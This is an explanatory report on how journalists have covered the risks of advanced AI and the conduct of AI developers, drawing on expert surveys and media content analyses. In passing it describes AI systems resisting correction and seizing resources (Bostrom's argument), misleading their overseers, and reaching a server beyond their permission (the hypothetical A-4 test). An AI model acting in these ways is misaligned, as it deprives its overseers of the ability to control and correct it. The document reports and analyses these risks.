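# How the press has covered the risks of advanced AI and the conduct of the companies building it

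## The warnings about advanced AI and what reporters can check

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models that companies train on very large amounts of text and other data. Only a few companies have the money and computers to train the most capable models. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and companies in China including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Below, "developer" means any of these companies.

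Many AI researchers have warned that more advanced systems could escape human control, and some have warned that such systems could kill everyone. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, signed by researchers and public figures, put the danger of extinction alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several AI developers share the worry but continue to build these systems. Reporting the warnings may take a journalist no more than a phone call. Finding out whether the companies are acting safely is much harder, because most of the danger is in the future and the companies hold much of the evidence about what is happening now.

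### What people fear

Loss of control is the fear with the fewest parallels in other technologies. Developers train a model on examples and rewards until it behaves as they want in tests, rather than writing out its goals as a programmer writes rules. A model could pass those tests and still have learned to pursue something its developers never intended. If it could also work alone for long stretches, copy itself to other computers or mislead the people watching it, developers might be unable to correct it or switch it off. They also cannot simply inspect the model to see what it has learned. Researchers could not yet explain in terms a person can follow how such models arrive at their outputs, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024).

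People can misuse an AI system that does what it is told, for example by getting its help with a virus or an attack on a power grid. This risk overlaps with the risk of AI acting on its own more than news stories tend to suggest. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind current AI, named engineered viruses and cyberattacks as ways a system acting on its own could kill people, as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. So when a developer tests whether a model can help design a pathogen, the result is relevant to both risks.

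*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes human extinction from the collapse of civilisation. People live all over the world, some depend little on modern infrastructure, and some could adapt after institutions fail. Anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction therefore has to name a further mechanism that would reach the survivors of a collapse, or one that works without a prior collapse. Experts often speak of "catastrophe" or "loss of control", either of which might or might not lead to extinction, so a headline that turns either term into "the end of humanity" changes the claim.

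Present harms are the damage AI already does. The 2024 interim report lists deepfakes, scams and biased outputs, and injuries to chatbot users and job losses also count. Reporters can investigate past cases of these harms. A fraud, for example, has a victim, a date and a bank record. There are no past cases of AI causing human extinction, so coverage of that risk relies on arguments, tests of what models can do now, and the judgement of specialists.

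### How seriously specialists take it

The longest-running survey of that judgement comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts collected the answers for the newest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues for AI research. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the results, the team got 2,052 replies, about one in ten, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

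One question was how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and the mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high figures. When the team pooled three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania points out that a quarter of the respondents put the chance at 1% or lower and another quarter put it at 25% or higher. He concludes that an outsider has no consensus to rely on. He seems right about the size of the risk, but less so about whether it deserves attention, since even the median answer of 10% is a chance of failure that nobody would accept for a bridge.

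The 2016 edition of the survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had 352 respondents. The 2023 edition had 2,778, and their answers to the extinction question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median has since doubled. But the newest answers were already about 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they don't show what researchers thought of the events of 2026.

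Critics have called the survey biased towards fear, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made this argument about the 2023 edition. One worry is that people who already fear AI are more likely to respond. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that her team hides the topic in the invitation, pays respondents, and in 2023 compared the people who answered with many who did not. She adds that a response rate of around 10% is to be expected when a survey is sent to 20,000 people. But a normal response rate does not show that the people who didn't respond share the views of those who did.

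The direction of any error is also unclear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys of this kind may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts itself thinks its sample includes too few staff from the leading developers, because those companies now publish less. An audience that really was self-selected, at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, gave a median answer of 50% when asked almost the same question before the talk began.

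Wording also affects the answers, on some questions far more than others. When AI Impacts asked by what year machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast was 2042. When it asked the same about automating every occupation, the forecast was 2098. The two events sound nearly alike, and the team cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. Answers to the extinction question have varied less. In 2023, respondents were randomly assigned one of three versions, and each version produced a median of 5% or 10%.

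Other studies ask different questions and so produce different numbers, which reporters can easily mix up. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a bad enough cyberattack might cause those losses without killing anyone. An earlier forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. When another team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. Portfolio points out that this does not contradict AI Impacts, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

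Part of the disagreement is about speed. If AI systems take over the work of AI research, each generation could help to build the next, and progress might become too fast for anyone to check. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in the late summer of 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers doubted explosive growth more than researchers at the developers did. Company staff may be less doubtful because they see results before anyone else does, or because their careers and money are tied to the belief that the results are momentous.

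Experts also disagree about whether present methods will lead to such systems. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reported on a small poll of 103 AI researchers, conducted by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. More than half thought that even human-level general AI would first need a technical breakthrough, and 37.9% named malicious use by people as the main danger of the next ten years. A low estimate of the risk can also rest on an unstated assumption. A reader commenting on Hanania's post remarked that some optimists surely assume governments will step in, in which case their optimism is no argument against stepping in.

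Journalists can use material like this to write accurate stories that leave quite different impressions. One story could report that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent loss of power. Another could report that AI researchers worry more about fake news than about rogue machines, since 83% found the spread of false information a matter of substantial or extreme concern, against 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. A third could report that they are split over slowing down, since 34% preferred faster progress, 34% slower, and 29% the current pace. Media scholars call this choice of aspects framing. They use the term agenda-setting for a separate effect, the influence of news on which issues the public thinks important, which depends largely on how often and how prominently a subject appears. Heavy coverage could therefore make AI extinction a widespread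 public worry even if no reporter had examined an AI developer.

### What evidence about a developer exists

The easiest documents to get are those the company publishes. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card comes out with a model and gives its test results and known dangers. The two are more useful together, because the card often shows, sometimes only in the dates, whether the company kept the promises in its framework. Anthropic also issues risk reports. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites two of these, from February and August 2026, along with the system cards of two models from April. It cites a redacted version of the August report. The weakness of all these documents is that the developer picks the tests, writes up the results and decides what to black out.

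Outside tests should fix that, but so far they have done so only in part. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a report on Anthropic after four of its researchers spent 11 weeks there. They concluded that AI development at the company, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly with the help of AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

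A reporter can confirm that METR was in the building, how long it stayed and what it concluded, but cannot check the data behind the conclusion. METR also had no right to be there. State laws, agreements with the White House and bills in Congress may eventually require independent audits, but for now each company decides whom to let in. Anthropic has said that it will give six METR staff access much like an employee's. Mother Jones judged that even this would leave them far less independent than bank examiners. The secrecy also hurts the company, because redacted findings, favorable or not, don't persuade anyone who already doubted them.

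Court filings are useful because a company does not control them. A lawsuit can force a company to disclose emails and board papers, and witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution. But each side selects what helps its case, and the papers may become public years after the events. Leaked documents can reach reporters sooner, but the leaker chooses what to release, and the reporter has to establish that the documents are real and complete enough not to mislead.

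Current and former employees of the developers know things that no document records. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that executives voice fears in private that they soften for the press. An editor can verify that he worked there. But the claim about the executives is one man's account, and it takes a second witness or a written message to bring it closer to something a newspaper can assert in its own voice.

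### Five questions

How deeply has the press examined a given developer? The yardstick from here on is a set of five questions.

1. What is the company building, and what danger does it admit? A developer may sell an office assistant while aiming at a system that does AI research by itself. A story about the assistant alone leaves out the part that 20 of the 25 researchers in the interviews by Field and colleagues found most worrying.

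2. Has it kept its own safety promises? To answer, a reporter needs the safety framework in the version that applied at the time, since a developer can rewrite its rules, and then a record of what the company did.

3. What do tests and incidents show, and who checked them? A failure rate that the developer measured and reported is evidence. The same rate from a tester with full access and no need of the developer's goodwill is much better evidence.

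4. Would its plan keep future systems under control? Here the honest answer may be that nobody knows. The 2024 interim report found no technique that gave a quantitative guarantee of safety for advanced general-purpose models. A journalist can still set out what the plan is, what it takes for granted, and which independent researchers think it would fail.

5. Do the benefits justify going on, and who decides? Documents can show what the benefits are and who signed off on the risk. They cannot settle the weighing, on which researchers themselves divide almost evenly. The 272 experts did agree on an awkward point about the second half of the question. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to the risks, and gave the most responsibility for addressing them to developers and to those who govern AI.

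Depth means the extent to which coverage answers these questions from documents, tests or named witnesses. It does not depend on the number of stories, because two hundred outlets repeating one quotation still rely on one witness. It does not depend on tone either. An article that finds a company has kept its word can have more depth than an alarming one, provided the reporter checked. It would be unfair to expect a 400-word news item to answer all five questions, so the standard applies to the whole body of coverage of a developer.

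Comparing companies by the number of critical stories about them would favor those that disclose less. A long system card gives reporters material for such stories, while a developer that publishes nothing gives them little to quote. With the five questions, a reporter can report which answers are missing because a company hasn't published the document.

### One launch, reported twice

Suppose a developer, Company A, releases a model named A-4. A reporter with an hour to write the story works from the press release and writes that Company A has launched its most capable model yet, which subscribers get this week. The story also includes the company's claims that A-4 can write software for a full working day without help, beats its rivals on most standard tests and is the safest model the company has made. Every sentence is accurate and the reporter has attributed every claim, but the story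 answers only half of the first question, the half about what the company is selling.

A second reporter takes a week and starts with the system card. Company A states there that it wants A-4 to take over much of the company's research, and it rates the model's skill at computer intrusion one step below the company's highest danger level. The reporter then finds the spring version of the safety framework, in which the company promised an outside test before any release. According to the card, the test took place nine days after the first customers got access. Company A replies that a trial with selected customers is not a release.

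The reporter calls the outside tester, who confirms on the record that in 3 of 200 runs A-4 tried to reach a server it had no permission to use. The company blames a faulty instruction, but the tester cannot confirm this because she had no access to the training records. Company A plans to have A-4 monitor later models. One named academic thinks this could work, while another thinks A-4 might share the faults of the models it monitors. The company has published no results showing whether it works. A hospital group describes the hours of paperwork that A-4 saves its nurses. The chief executive approved the launch, and no public body had the power to delay it.

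The second story is longer and its headline is harder to write. The reporter never calls Company A reckless, and a reader might conclude that, apart from those nine days, the company behaved rather well.

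## Coverage before ChatGPT, 2010 to 2022

The press wrote little about AI for most of the 2010s. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, counted the articles in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal that a news database lists under AI. They found very few before 2016, after which the number rose to a peak in 2019 and then fell over the next few years. Coverage surged in 2023, after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The first well-known warnings about extinction therefore came when most newspapers hardly covered AI.

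### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

The New York Times had already run a front-page story in 2009 about a meeting at Asilomar, California, where computer scientists debated whether to limit research that might lead to people losing control of computer systems.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford University philosopher Nick Bostrom made what became a famous argument that a machine better than people at nearly every mental task could be dangerous without hating anyone. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, he argued, so a machine with a badly chosen goal would have reason to take resources and resist correction. His best-known example is a paperclip-making system that turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips.

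Two celebrities brought the idea to a much larger audience. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in October 2014 and suggested that governments should oversee it. That December, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Neither was an AI researcher, and reporters could cover their remarks without reading Bostrom. Bostrom argued that a system might understand human morality perfectly well and still have no reason to act on it. But one of the two reasons a 2015 New York Times article gave for the men's worry was that machines which make decisions "don't have morality and likely never will", and a reader could conclude from this that the remedy is to teach machines right from wrong.

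Pictures added to the confusion. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* mentions articles illustrated with a still of a killer robot from the Terminator films. Such an image suggests that AI needs a body and malice to be dangerous, but Bostrom's argument requires neither. It also makes the worry easy to dismiss, because readers know the robot is fictional.

In December 2015 Musk, the investor Sam Altman and several researchers founded OpenAI as a nonprofit to build advanced AI for the benefit of everyone. Musk, who had warned about the technology, was now helping to pay for its development. A reporter could have asked whether building it was a sensible response to the danger, and how anyone would know if OpenAI was doing it safely.

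### How a content analysis works

Some headlines about AI from 2010 to 2022 were frightening and others were gushing. To learn which were typical, researchers use content analysis, in which they answer the same questions about each article in a sample. The work of Vicsek and colleagues is an example.

The study covered three American dailies from 1 July 2021 to 30 June 2022, ending five months before ChatGPT appeared. It included articles that the database listed under AI and that dealt with AI in the title or first paragraph. That left 208 articles: 100 from The Wall Street Journal, 60 from The New York Times and 48 from The Washington Post. These rules affect the result because they exclude, for example, a long piece on Google's business that first discusses AI in its tenth paragraph.

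The next step was the codebook, a list of questions with rules for answering them. It had 40 variables, such as whether an article mentioned benefits or costs, which of the two dominated, whom it quoted, and whether it dealt with the past, present or future. The rules settled doubtful cases in advance. For example, a benefit counted if the article called it certain or possible, but not if the article called it unlikely.

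Three graduate students then did the coding. To check that they were applying the rules in the same way, the team compared their answers on a subset of the articles, using a measure called Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Simple percentages can mislead. Suppose two coders read 100 articles looking for mentions of mass unemployment, and each finds them in two articles, with no overlap. They agree on 96 of the 100 articles but not on a single mention, and alpha is about zero. The three students generally scored above 0.80, the level researchers usually ask for.

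A high alpha means that other people using the same codebook would probably get similar counts, but the codebook may still leave out things that matter. For example, coders could label both a careful investigation that finds a cancer scanner works and a rewritten press release about the same scanner as "mostly benefits". None of the studies below measured depth in the sense of the five questions, so their figures are only indirect evidence of it.

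### A year of costs, benefits and hype

Benefits dominated in 46% of the 208 articles and costs in 37%. This modest lean towards benefits depends heavily on The Wall Street Journal, which supplied nearly half the sample. Benefits dominated in 58% of the Journal's articles, 38% of the Times's and 29% of the Post's. If each newspaper counted equally, the totals would be about 42% for benefits and 40% for costs.

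The most common complaint was that AI did not work very well. About 53% of the 208 articles mentioned its shortcomings, while 57% described AI as fast, capable or working as intended, and some did both. A quarter mentioned bias or inequality, and a fifth mentioned surveillance or privacy. Only five mentioned massive job losses, although commentators had predicted them throughout the 2010s. Just a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

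The team counted hype separately from benefits. They defined a hype period as one with both grandiose language and rising coverage, and the year they studied did not clearly have either. Most articles used neither the language of hype nor that of disappointment. Disappointment was the more common of the two, as in a 2021 New York Times article on how IBM's Watson had failed to live up to its promises. Hype was usually confined to a sentence or two connected to somebody from the industry. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were almost absent, and articles that used them tended to criticise them as unrealistic.

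This account of journalism is more favourable than the one its critics usually give. Nine in ten articles concentrated on the present, and scepticism about the products of 2021 may well have been justified. But the focus on the present left readers badly prepared for 2022. Vicsek and colleagues note that articles that keep pointing out what AI cannot yet do may imply that the future will look much the same.

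### Who did the talking

Vicsek and colleagues recorded whether the people quoted in an article had a stake in the AI product it described. Those with a stake included university researchers presenting their own systems, who may want funding or simply be proud of their work.

| Whom the article quoted | Articles | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 21% | 71% |
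| People with a stake and others | 115 | 32% | 46% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 71% | 12% |

It is unclear from these figures whether adding one outside voice makes a story more critical, because the type of story affects both the sources and the tone. A story about a product launch has a vendor to quote and benefits to describe, while an article on biased software may have had no vendor willing to talk. Reporters can also supply criticism without an outside source. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% of those in The New York Times dealt mainly with drawbacks, against 7% in The Wall Street Journal. These percentages rest on very few cases, since there were only 52 such articles across three newspapers.

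Former company employees appeared as sources in 32 articles, 56% of which focused mainly on AI's downsides. One was Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company dismissed her after a dispute. Activists appeared in eight articles, seven of which focused mainly on downsides.

Companies had dominated earlier coverage too. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) studied eight months of reporting in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots. A third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. The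 industry sources were mostly chief executives and other senior managers. Musk appeared in 12% of the articles, but that figure does not separate coverage of his warnings from coverage of his cars.

*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) coded 399 articles published in five newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. It sampled each newspaper in proportion to its output, so about two thirds of the articles must have come from The New York Times. People from companies were sources in 65% of the articles and scientists in 29%. Business and the economy was the main topic in 35%, and 51 of those articles discussed only benefits, while 15 discussed only risks.

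Most news mentions of leading academic AI researchers went to those with industry ties, so academics were often not an independent alternative to company sources. In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) searched 114 news outlets for mentions of the 150 most cited academic AI researchers in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. Only 16% of these researchers had ties to industry, but they received 64.8% of the mentions. They accounted for 18.3% of the academic citations, so their prominence in research does not explain the attention. More than half the researchers in each country had no news mentions.

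The cause could run in either direction. Technology companies have large press offices, and one British journalist estimated getting at least one email a day that mentioned AI. But companies also hire academics who are already famous. Reporters interviewed for the study also said that once they find someone who speaks well and calls back, they keep quoting that person, and some admitted to taking quotations from other outlets' stories. A researcher who gets into one article is therefore likely to appear in several, and readers may mistake that repetition for agreement among experts.

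### How much room loss of control got

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) provides the longest record. Horvitz worked at Microsoft and had co-chaired the panel that met at Asilomar. Fast and Horvitz searched more than 3 million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated it from pessimistic to optimistic, and chose from a list any hopes or fears it expressed.

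Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, but the share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the end of the period. By then, "doomsday" had become one of the newspaper's own keywords most closely associated with AI. Fast and Horvitz found a similar rise in Reddit posts between 2010 and 2015.

The tripling was from a small base. The workers found 231 mentions of the fear in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average. Even that count may be too high, because Fast and Horvitz included a mention if just one of the three workers saw it. They chose this rule after checking it on another topic, military uses of AI. There it produced about one false alarm in every five paragraphs, but requiring two votes would have missed about 40% of the genuine cases.

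Chuan and colleagues recorded which risks each article mentioned and rated how specifically it discussed them. Articles tended to be fairly concrete about job losses, privacy and misuse, more so than about any of the benefits, but vague about threats to human existence. The lack of past cases explains some of this vagueness. But Bostrom had offered a step-by-step argument that journalists could explain and critics could dispute, whereas a vague paragraph about robots taking over gives readers no specific claim to accept or reject.

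Computers made larger samples possible. For *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (2022), Nguyen and Hekman collected 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 by The New York Times, The Guardian and the technology outlets Wired and Gizmodo. Their program grouped articles with similar distinctive words, meaning words that appeared often in one article and rarely in the others, and the researchers named the 14 groups. Two people who sorted 210 randomly chosen articles by hand agreed with the program 90% of the time.

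The largest group, with 691 articles, or about a fifth of the total, was named "Robots in Culture". Its typical words included "robot", "fiction" and "novel", but it was something of a catch-all, and not all of its articles were about science fiction. It was more than twice the size of any other group except the one on research. Its size helps to explain why an editor might think of using a picture of the Terminator to illustrate a story about AI.

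Nguyen and Hekman found that coverage grew more critical over the decade. They searched for four dangers, namely biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and false information, but had no category for loss of control, so the growing criticism they measured concerns present harms. More than half the articles mentioned at least one of the four dangers, but the mentions varied widely by topic. Bias came up in 69% of the articles about government and regulation but only 11% of those about developing the technology. Journalists scrutinised AI most once organisations had started using it on people, and much less while developers were building it.

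### Too alarmed or too trusting?

People who build AI often remember the coverage of these years as hostile. Zachary Lipton, then an assistant professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, complained in The Guardian of "sensationalised crap". Nielsen reports hearing company technologists complain in private about relentlessly negative stories that dwell on killer robots.

Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, looked for a negative bias in news coverage of AI and concluded that the evidence did not support the claim. Sentiment analysis uses software to score the emotional tone of a text. Fast and Horvitz point out that this can mislead, because a negative tone is not the same as pessimism about AI. A story about a scanner that catches tumours early may be full of words like "cancer" and "death". However, human readers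 reached much the same conclusion. Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors reviewed 30 published studies and, according to Nielsen's summary, found that coverage had increased strongly, was mostly positive and focused on economics. Nielsen is not neutral in this dispute, since he co-wrote two of the studies that accuse the press of being too trusting, but he did not write the review.

Coverage of AI was most favorable in medicine. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* examined 90 newspaper articles on AI in health and found that 78 were positive and four negative. *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI*, by another team, found that very few articles discussed the ethical, legal and social implications of using AI for diagnosis.

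Politics accounts for some of the variation. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere, 2024) analysed 7,840 articles and found more aversion to AI in liberal-leaning outlets than in conservative-leaning ones. It attributed part of the difference to liberal outlets' greater concern that AI would magnify social biases. The articles date from May 2019 to May 2021 and came from outlets including the liberal-leaning New York Times and the conservative-leaning New York Post, according to Virginia Tech's *How certain media talks about artificial intelligence* (2023). An executive who mostly reads The New York Times and The Washington Post could reasonably think the press as a whole dislikes AI.

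The counts support the view that the coverage was too trusting, at least on sourcing. The case is weaker on tone, because much of the coverage was about useful, everyday products that no one saw as a threat to civilisation. The figures also weaken Lipton's complaint less than they might seem to, because sensational reporting can be wildly optimistic as well as frightening, and stories that do not mention killer robots can still be inaccurate.

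In 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica showed that journalists could test an algorithm's predictions themselves. It obtained the risk scores that a commercial program had given to more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county, and checked who was charged with new crimes over the next two years. Among defendants who were not charged again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high risk. The company that made the program disputed the analysis. Because ProPublica published its data, statisticians could debate which measure of fairness is right, and they have done so ever since. But ProPublica was studying a far simpler program than the models OpenAI was building, and a harm that had already happened.

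### The 2020 profile of OpenAI

In February 2020, MIT Technology Review published Karen Hao's *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world*, the closest thing to such an examination of a leading developer. Until then, reporters had mostly covered OpenAI's research results, famous founders and money. Hao asked whether the organisation was living up to its own principles.

Hao could measure OpenAI against its 2018 charter, which stated that the organisation's primary duty was to humanity. The charter also promised to cooperate with other institutions, and to stop competing with and start helping any other safety-minded project that came close to building human-level AI first. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could pay investors a limited profit, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Hao spent three days at the office and conducted nearly three dozen interviews with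 current and former employees, collaborators, friends of the organisation and outside experts. She concluded that competition and the need for funding had eroded the founding ideals of openness and collaboration. She also reported on an unannounced OpenAI project to train a system on images, text and other data with enormous computing power.

Hao's reporting had limits that later investigations would share. Many of her sources insisted on anonymity, so readers could not judge what each person knew or wanted. She showed that OpenAI's conduct had drifted from its public image, but she could not show whether its systems were dangerous. A more secretive OpenAI could in principle have been a more careful one, since in 2019 it had at first withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2, saying people might misuse it. Hao also could not compare OpenAI's conduct with a safety framework, because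 the leading developers did not begin to publish them until 2023.

### Which of the five questions reporters asked

Reporters wrote a great deal about companies' products, which covered the easier half of the first question, what a company is building. They wrote less about the other half, what danger it admits. Hao's account of the unannounced project was a rare look at what a developer was aiming for. For most of this period, she was also nearly alone in pursuing the second question, whether a developer had kept its promises.

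Reporters answered the third question, about tests and incidents, well where AI was already affecting people, as ProPublica did. They had little to report about the most capable models because there was hardly any outside safety testing of them.

Press interest in who makes decisions about AI, the second half of the fifth question, was growing. Nguyen and Hekman's group of articles on AI and government grew from two in 2012 to 84 in 2019. Vicsek and colleagues found that 27% of the articles they coded raised power, regulation or oversight. In Britain, though, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen found that coverage treated AI mainly as a private commercial matter, which leaves citizens little to decide except as consumers.

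Journalists rarely asked the fourth question, whether a developer's plan would keep future systems under control. They had little reason to while most of them, and many of their sources, thought those systems were a long way off. In June 2022, after a Google engineer claimed that the company's chatbot was sentient, a Washington Post columnist wondered whether people had created something they could not govern. In the same newspaper that week, Gebru and her former colleague Margaret Mitchell urged the media to stop being dazzled by such systems and to hold the companies that built them accountable.

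## Extinction warnings in the news, 2023 to 2025

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles about AI from the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. Media attention to AI rose tenfold, from what was already a historic high. They also classified more than 49,000 sentences by the situation each one describes and the roles of those involved. After the release, experts and political leaders became more central to the coverage, and articles tied AI more closely to danger.

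In the spring of 2023, experts issued three public warnings about advanced AI in about ten weeks, each backed by at least one famous person.

### Three warnings in ten weeks

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale dangers from technology, published the first of these warnings in March 2023. Its open letter called on all AI developers to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter asked whether people should let machines flood the news with untruth, automate all the jobs, build minds that might replace humans, and risk losing control of civilisation. It left most of the reasoning behind the last two questions to works cited in a footnote, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

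The New York Times and Reuters both put Musk first in their headlines. He was the best-known signatory, but he had also left OpenAI's board and begun setting up a rival company, so the press covered his motives too. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who had written a book on how people might keep control of AI, also signed, but his name attracts fewer readers.

Within days, Reuters asked some of the researchers cited in the letter's footnotes what they thought of it, and several objected. One was Margaret Mitchell, who the year before had urged the media to hold AI companies accountable. She complained that the drafters took questionable ideas for granted and ignored the harm AI was already doing.

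That week TIME ran an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on the control of advanced AI for two decades and thought a six-month pause was far too little. At a White House briefing, a Fox News correspondent read out his prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the room laughed. The press secretary replied in general terms about the administration's AI policy, and neither she nor the correspondent discussed Yudkowsky's reasons for the prediction.

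On 1 May 2023 The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI. The article covered false images, lost jobs and misuse by "bad actors", as well as machines that might become smarter than people. Some other outlets reported only the last of these risks. Columbia Journalism Review, in an article on alarmist coverage, listed a headline in which the "Godfather of AI" warned that "AI could kill humans and there might be no way to stop it".

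Longer interviews better explained the reasoning behind the warnings. Hinton told MIT Technology Review that digital systems might learn better than brains do, because thousands of identical copies can each study something different and then share the results at once. He also gave the core of Bostrom's argument, that more power helps with almost any goal. Hinton denied that he had left Google to criticise it, and wrote that the company had acted very responsibly. Reporters needed to check that claim about a developer's conduct as much as they would have checked an accusation.

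The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement on 30 May. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told The New York Times that he kept the text to one sentence because a long list of remedies would have diluted the message. The brevity helped persuade the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to sign, along with hundreds of researchers who disagreed about much else. It also left journalists with very little to report except the names. Reporters could still have asked each of the three chief executives what his company would do differently after he signed.

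Some outlets tried to explain the reasoning behind the warnings. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023) recounts that BBC News took four dangers from the center's website. People might turn AI into a weapon, for instance by using drug-discovery tools to make chemical weapons. Misinformation might destabilise society, a few people might gain oppressive power, or humans might become helplessly dependent on machines. The BBC told readers that experts feared extinction, but only the first of these dangers is plainly a way of killing large numbers of people, and none involves a system that resists its makers. The center's list had eight items, and the BBC left out the ones about systems that deceive people or seek power.

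### What British readers saw

Nerlich, who had worked at the University of Nottingham, wanted to know how the British press had reached this point. In June 2023 she searched a news database for articles that mentioned AI and used the phrase "existential risk". She found about 200 in UK newspapers, the oldest from 2007. She surveyed them without coding them, so her account is an informed reader's impression. Because "existential risk" is a specialist's phrase, her search would also have missed tabloid articles that wrote about machines wiping us out without using it.

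A few people dominated the articles for years, chiefly the astronomer Martin Rees, Bostrom and Musk. Hinton and Altman joined them in 2023. The articles often compared AI to bombs. When Rees and others set up a centre at Cambridge in 2012 to study existential risks, some tabloids called it the centre for "Terminator studies".

Researchers use "alignment" for the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want, and the fear of losing control of AI is largely a fear that nobody will solve this problem. When Nerlich began drafting her survey, she had heard the word only in connection with car tyres. She follows science news for a living, so few ordinary newspaper readers can have known its AI meaning either. She picks out one article that did explain it, a Financial Times essay from April 2023 on the race to build "God-like" AI. The essay described what OpenAI and DeepMind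 were doing about alignment and reported that the problem remained essentially unsolved. It appeared six weeks before the extinction statement and directly answered the fourth of the five questions, whether a developer's plan would keep future systems under control.

For *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, Roe and Perkins (2023) collected 671 British headlines from 1 January to 30 May 2023 that named AI or a chatbot, and grouped them by theme. The monthly count rose from 38 in January to 195 in May. The largest theme was "impending danger", with 248 headlines (37%). Explanations of the products accounted for 26%, praise for what AI could do 13%, and mistakes or misuse 11%.

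The 37% includes headlines about dangers other than extinction, so it overstates the share about extinction alone. One of the three examples that Roe and Perkins print for the theme is a Daily Mail headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk. Another, from The Independent, has Musk warning of "annihilation" while launching his own chatbot. Nobody counted the two kinds separately. The study period also ended on the day the extinction statement came out, so the study can have included very little coverage of the statement, the year's biggest extinction story.

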